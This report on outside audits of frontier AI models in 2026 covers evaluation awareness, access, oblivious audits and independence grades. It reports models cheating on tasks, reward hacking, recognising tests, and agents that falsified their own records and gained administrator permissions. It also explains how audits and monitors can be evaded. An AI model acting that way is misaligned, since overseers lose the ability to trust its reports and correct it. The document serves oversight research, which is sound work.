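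More time would not have solved every problem that evaluators reported in 2026. METR failed to get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not blame a deadline. The model had cheated so often that discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An extra month might have let METR write tasks that were harder to cheat on, but it would not have replaced the deep access to internal systems that METR says a search for hidden misbehaviour requires.

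### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator declining to give a verdict. In its own list, Apollo says only that it declined to provide a formal assessment. The reason appears in Anthropic's system card, in a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

Apollo received an early version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, eight working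 days after Apollo received the second version.

The reason was evaluation awareness combined with the time needed to get around it. Anthropic wrote that the work had not produced conclusive results and that it still wanted outside testing from Apollo and others. The summary does not support the idea that Apollo found something alarming and kept quiet, and it does not report that Apollo asked for more time or that Anthropic refused.

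Evaluation awareness alone probably doesn't explain the decision, because in May 2026 Apollo published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. Apollo has not explained the difference. It may have had more time with Muse Spark, had better tests by then, or used a different standard.

The UK AI Security Institute asked a narrower question about the same model, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research inside a company, and found no sabotage in its tests. It also found that Opus 4.6 was better than two earlier Claude models at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the earlier models. Yet when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time.

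The institute published these limits with its findings. It warned that the model might sabotage work extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. It also said that it had tested only a few scenarios and no other kinds of risk. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model as well as the early version.

Both decisions are defensible. Apollo's refusal prevented anyone from citing a weak test as a clean result, but it left the public with almost no information from Apollo about the model. The institute gave readers a usable result, at the risk that some would remember "no sabotage" and forget the conditions. Apollo could perhaps have informed the public and still prevented misuse of the test by publishing its preliminary results in more detail under the same warning.

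### Minimum periods and releases that wait

The most direct remedy is a minimum period of access, such as the Forum's 20 business days. This helps little unless the agreement also specifies what the evaluator gets on the first day. Otherwise, a company could begin the period by providing an early version of the model, a low limit on requests and half of the documents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* assumes that staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. It bases this assumption on the EU code of practice, which calls for adequate staffing. If an evaluator instead spreads the same few people over more models, a longer period adds nothing to C.

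Extra staff can't fully replace extra days either. Four people working for five days put in the same 20 days of work as one person working for 20 days, but some steps have to happen in order. An evaluator has to see a strange result before designing a test to explain it, and may need the result of that test before designing the next one.

There may also be too few evaluators. Apollo's list includes work on six models released between 5 February and 9 July 2026. One team working on them in turn, at 20 business days each, would have needed 24 of the 26 weeks from early January to 9 July, leaving little time to develop new tests. Two of the six, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on the same day, so Apollo would have needed a second team or one company would have had to wait.

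A stricter rule would hold the release until the audit is finished, which would give the company a reason to hand over data quickly. When the release date is fixed, any delay in handing over data leaves the auditor less time, and the company loses nothing. Under the stricter rule, SecureBio's missing fifth day would have delayed OpenAI's release by a day instead of narrowing the assessment.

A release worth millions of dollars a day would give the company a strong reason to press the auditor for a quick approval. An auditor could also keep asking for extensions to avoid a difficult decision. One way to limit both problems would be to set the audit's length in advance and extend it only for listed reasons, such as late data or a serious finding that needs a repeat test. The release could then go ahead on the agreed date even if the report was unfavourable, unless the law gave someone the power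 to stop it.

### Starting earlier and checking afterwards

Evaluators could avoid much of the delay by starting during training. Apollo has called for third-party assessments of training runs, and METR's November agreement with OpenAI covers one such run. Suppose evaluators need 15 days to design and debug their tests and five days to run them. If they design and debug the tests on early versions of the model, only the last five days of work have to wait for the final version. They can then report any differences between the versions to check whether their earlier work still applies.

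Starting audits earlier also helps with risks that arise before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations have tested model versions remotely, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have required an audit of that model.

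Audit findings start to go out of date after a release. Brundage and colleagues want them to expire automatically, as certificates would, when an assumption behind them no longer holds. They also suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in periodic deep reviews and carry out separate reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as the model's behaviour for customers and the settings of the system around it.

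Expiry dates work only if somebody outside the company can tell when the system has changed. A company might regard a new safety filter as a minor update even if the audit's main finding depended on the old one. The auditor could reduce this problem by listing the components each finding depends on and rerunning a few tests on the public system. That would not work for internal systems, where the auditor would still need access or honest notice of changes from the company.

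Continuous monitoring also creates new work for reviewers. If a monitor raises 200 alerts a day and each takes six minutes to read, reviewers need 20 hours a day to read them all. Two reviewers working eight-hour days would fall further behind every day. They could raise the alert threshold, but they would then miss more weaker signals. Monitoring software therefore shifts part of the capacity problem to alert review and doesn't solve it.

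### The case for quick, narrow audits

Delay can also hurt people outside the company. If a new model has better safeguards than the one it replaces, customers keep using the older model while they wait. A careful company that waits two months may lose business to one that does not. As long as outside testing is mostly voluntary, a company that expects a long delay may stop inviting evaluators. Companies also have to assign staff to support the evaluators and protect confidential material for the whole period. These arguments against delay are weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because a few weeks of lost use would be small compared with the possible harm.

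Short audits can be useful when the question is narrow. Three days may be enough to check whether a known flaw still exists in a new version, or whether a model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of questions, because the evaluator already has the tests and knows what a bad result looks like. That is much less likely to be enough time to find an unknown flaw or to judge whether a model behaves well only when its prompts look like a test.

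Auditors who work quickly can protect readers by stating on the first page which version they tested, how long the work took, which planned tests they left out and which odd results they had no time to explain. They should also avoid a general verdict. Another evaluator can check and extend a claim such as "We found no sabotage in 300 trials of four tasks", whereas readers may take "we found no significant risk" to mean that the auditors looked everywhere. If the missing tests concern a danger serious enough to stop a release, the report should say that the evidence does not yet support releasing the model, even if every completed test went well.

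## What better access and independent evidence can correct

An auditor with plenty of time still depends on the company for the model, the records and often the tools for analysing them. Technical methods can reduce that dependence, but they help more with some audit questions than with others.

A well-known argument for deeper access comes from a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams audit a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, or whether the second team could have found the objective with more queries.

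### Measuring what an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues study such trade-offs by simulating the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer one audit question. They vary the probe's access, data and computing power. Access ranges from the model's final answer, to the raw score behind it, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation. Data means the number of queries, and computing power means the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe. For each combination of resources on a grid, the researchers train a probe and test it on cases it has not seen. They then draw curves through the combinations that are equally accurate.

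| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the fairness gap? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Hidden layers |
| Did the developer swap the answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | Raw scores and hidden layers | A larger probe, or more than about 100 queries |
| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output | Deeper layers and a larger probe |

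A classifier's fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. An auditor can estimate the gap from the decisions alone, but needs a lot of them. With 50 applicants from each group, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 0.10, and with 5,000 from each, by about 0.01. In the experiments, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

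In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers picked the closest input that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They measured each probe by the chance that it would rate a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.50. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

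Those gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, although the average includes probes with very few queries. The simulated developer also handed over the genuine hidden layers for the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues expect forging whole layers to be harder than flipping an answer, but their simulated developer did not try to forge any.

In the third task, the language models had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive the user about simple factual statements. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company could give an auditor most of the benefit on this task by sharing only that layer. It couldn't do the same for swapped answers, where the layer at the other end of the network also helped.

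### When one resource can replace another

More queries can replace access only if the answers contain the information the auditor is missing, as they do when the auditor is measuring a fairness gap. But a bare yes or no doesn't show which input produced it, so more answers would reveal a swapped input only if the auditor could reconstruct the model from them.

Lie detection falls in between. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A company that refuses to share a layer could make up for much of the loss by supplying many more transcripts, but how much this helps depends on the model. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with too little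 access.

These exchange rates are a poor basis for a contract with a leading AI company. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data. The largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, whereas the August 2026 investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, so the experiments are almost no help in estimating how much computing power an auditor needs to run analysis agents. The published curves also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and a real auditor would not know which run was best.

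The more serious problem is that the researchers knew the right answers and could train their probes on labelled lies, while an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has no such labels. When Goyal and colleagues tried their best-equipped probes on new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore also report which lies it was trained on.

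### Hiding which questions count

The fairness result assumes that the company gives an auditor the same answers it gives its customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose an audit for companies that don't. They cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its advertising library for scams, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made its service look cleaner to the regulators than it was.

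Cheating on a fairness test can take very little effort. If an auditor sends 400 queries, half about each group, changing two answers is enough to shrink the gap by 0.01. An oblivious audit, in which the company does not learn which answers the auditor reads, makes this harder:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table that would expose any later change.
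3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the applications at random and includes a few "canaries", which are cases whose usual answer the auditor already knows, for example from the company's public service.
4. The auditor fetches those answers by private information retrieval. The company's computer processes an encrypted request against the whole table without learning which entry it concerns, and only the auditor can decrypt the reply.
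5. The auditor calculates the fairness gap and checks the canaries. If a canary's answer differs from the usual one, the company has probably altered the table.

The company can still falsify answers before it sends the digest. But since it doesn't know which sample will count, it has to shrink the gap across the whole set and leave a margin for an unlucky draw. That margin requires more false answers, which raises the chance that at least one falls on a canary.

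A larger set gives no protection without that margin. Shrinking the gap by 0.01 requires changing two answers out of 400 or ten out of 2,000. Both are 0.5% of the set, and the chance that a canary lands on a changed answer depends on that percentage.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how often an audit would detect a company trying to hide half of the gap between two groups, using models trained on three datasets. For the racial gap in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 50 canaries raised the chance of detection from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% in an oblivious one. For the gender gap in a credit-card dataset, the chance rose from 20% to 36%. For hate-speech data in which the smaller language group made up 8% of the cases, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because a company can shift a small group's average by changing very few answers.

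These rates come from formulas rather than live audits, and they probably make the method look better than it is. For the racial gap in COMPAS, the calculation assumes the company changes 156 answers, which removes the gap entirely. By a standard statistical approximation, about 94 changes would be enough to give the company the 80% chance of passing that the test assumes it wants. Fifty canaries would then catch the company about 75% of the time, only a modest improvement on 68%.

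The cryptography is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds to look up an answer in a one-gibibyte table, not counting the initial setup. The company does not have to change its model. Its main extra work is answering more questions, twice as many in these tests. That adds very little computation for a loan classifier but could add a lot for an AI agent that works on each task for hours.

The method also assumes that a regulator can force the company to take part, that the candidate set resembles real use, and that the company usually can't recognise the canaries. The digest proves that the table stayed the same, but not that the deployed model produced it. Language models add the problem of evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could do so on all 2,000 questions, even if it can't tell which 400 count.

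### Grading an audit's independence

Keeping the questions secret does not help with logs the company wrote before the audit, or with an analysis agent the auditor borrows from the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first published in September 2026, covers both cases and grades an audit's independence on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
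|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The company, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | The company, but only by inventing records before an outside witness logs them |
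| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and fixed software checks back up the AI | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor (3) who ran the company's model (0) on the company's logs (1) would get 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this by pointing out that a company seeking an undeserved good verdict only needs to exploit the weakest part.

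The middle scale exists because similar AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then n reviewers are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, since 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. Using models from several companies therefore helps less than the number of models suggests. This is why the top grade also calls for fixed software checks, such as a program that matches each invoice to an order.

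The auditor first lists the AI systems involved, identifies who pays, hosts and instructs each party, and compares the systems' components. If the company won't disclose what its model has in common with the auditor's, the second grade cannot exceed 1. The auditor then grades each important record and tests the audited agent. A named person, never an AI system, signs the opinion and publishes it with the three grades.

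Each important record must also state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. When one verification company copied the contents of 3,413 public web addresses, it had to exclude 82 copies that might have been incomplete. Of these, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's own software. A digital signature on such a file would prove that nobody had altered the copy, but not that it was complete.

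Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much the grades might matter. In their calculation, an outside firm that uses the company's AI model on tamper-evident records finds and reports 8.9% of the missed faults of the type it handles worst. An internal team with a different model and the best records reports 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the error rates behind these figures rather than measuring them, so the percentages should not be applied to real audits. The ordering is still a useful warning against paying for an outside firm and then letting it analyse everything with the company's model.

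Under the same assumptions, audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% on their worst type of fault. The overall grade does not show this variation, so readers should look at all three numbers.

### The August 2026 investigation on these scales

The following grades for the investigation of OpenAI's agents are a new application of the protocol, not Ghanem and Al-Bander's own assessment.

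The investigation gets **grade 2 for control of the auditor**. METR and Redwood were separate from OpenAI, and METR took no fee, but OpenAI invited the investigators, which rules out grade 3.

The grade for **shared AI components** is 0 or 1. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI hosted and which had also taken part in the incident. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the main model involved, so the grade is capped at 1 for undisclosed components. Findings that a person checked directly against the transcripts should get a higher grade, because under the protocol a human who repeats a check counts as sharing no components with the audited system.

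**Evidence: 1.** OpenAI controlled the logs, and even this grade is generous because it rests on the assumption that agents cannot alter their own records unnoticed. Some of these agents had falsified theirs. The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster running the software that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board before it was copied, but could not rule it out.

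The overall grade is therefore 1 at best, and having someone else pay for the computing would not raise it. To reach 2, the investigators would have needed another company's model to read the transcripts, and OpenAI would have needed an outside witness for its logs while the agents were running. Investigators can request a different model after an incident, but the company has to arrange the witness beforehand.

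The findings can be correct despite a low grade. The investigators traced random board messages to their authors, which gave good evidence that the final set of transcripts was nearly complete, but none of the three grades reflects this.

### What an automated auditor is given to read

Switching to another company's model does not guarantee a stable result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much an automated audit changes with the material the auditor receives. They used Petri, a program in which one AI model, the auditor, invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour in a target model. Other models then score the behaviour from 1 to 10.

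One behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Some auditors received no extra material. Others received a real codebase, which earlier work had found could make invented scenarios more realistic. A third group received transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper describing that benchmark. The table gives average scores, nearly all from 20 audits.

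| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With the same auditor, Grok 4.5 could thus look almost free of reward hacking or strongly prone to it. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, so the transcripts were not the main cause. The auditor had probably picked up ideas from the abstract about how to provoke the behaviour.

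With another team's description of reward hacking and a library of codebases, scores still fell for three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised the scores. Neither kind of material consistently affected sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure) or compliance with harmful instructions.

These scores don't measure the model's true rate of reward hacking. A high score shows that some scenario can provoke the behaviour. A low score may mean that the codebase narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor came up with, or that the model behaves better in realistic settings, and Slater and colleagues could not tell which. A company that supplies its code in good faith might therefore lower its own score.

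Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. An auditor could go further by fixing the material and instructions in advance and publishing the results of every version. Otherwise, a company or an auditor could run several versions and report only the result it liked best. This problem arises before any verdict, so it is separate from the risk that a company's explanation will persuade an AI auditor to change its verdict.

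An auditor who avoids the audited company's tools by using an outside model may also find that the outside company's safeguards prevent the test. In the tests of harmful compliance, OpenAI's filters flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it, except when the auditor had a codebase.

### What no access method can fix

Better access does not show auditors what falls outside an audit's scope. If OpenAI had given the investigators perfect, independently witnessed records for 26 June to 13 July, they still could not have seen agents complete the unfinished joint project on 19 July. An oblivious audit of a public chatbot would also reveal nothing about a more capable model that the company used only in-house.

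Access also does not include a right to publish. Deeper access can give the company more control over the report, because more of the findings then rest on confidential information, as METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol partly did. An auditor who negotiates for access to a model's hidden layers should therefore also negotiate for the right to describe what they find there.

Auditors also have to be willing to report the faults they find. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors always reported them. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model is more realistic because it allows for an auditor who finds a fault and doesn't report it. In Gujarat's old pollution audits, the equipment for measuring chimney gas existed, but auditors had little reason to report what it would have shown.

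Tamper-evident records can help indirectly, because they let a second auditor check the first one's work years later. This makes it riskier for the first auditor to leave something out. But it works only if someone other than the company and the first auditor has the right to open the records.
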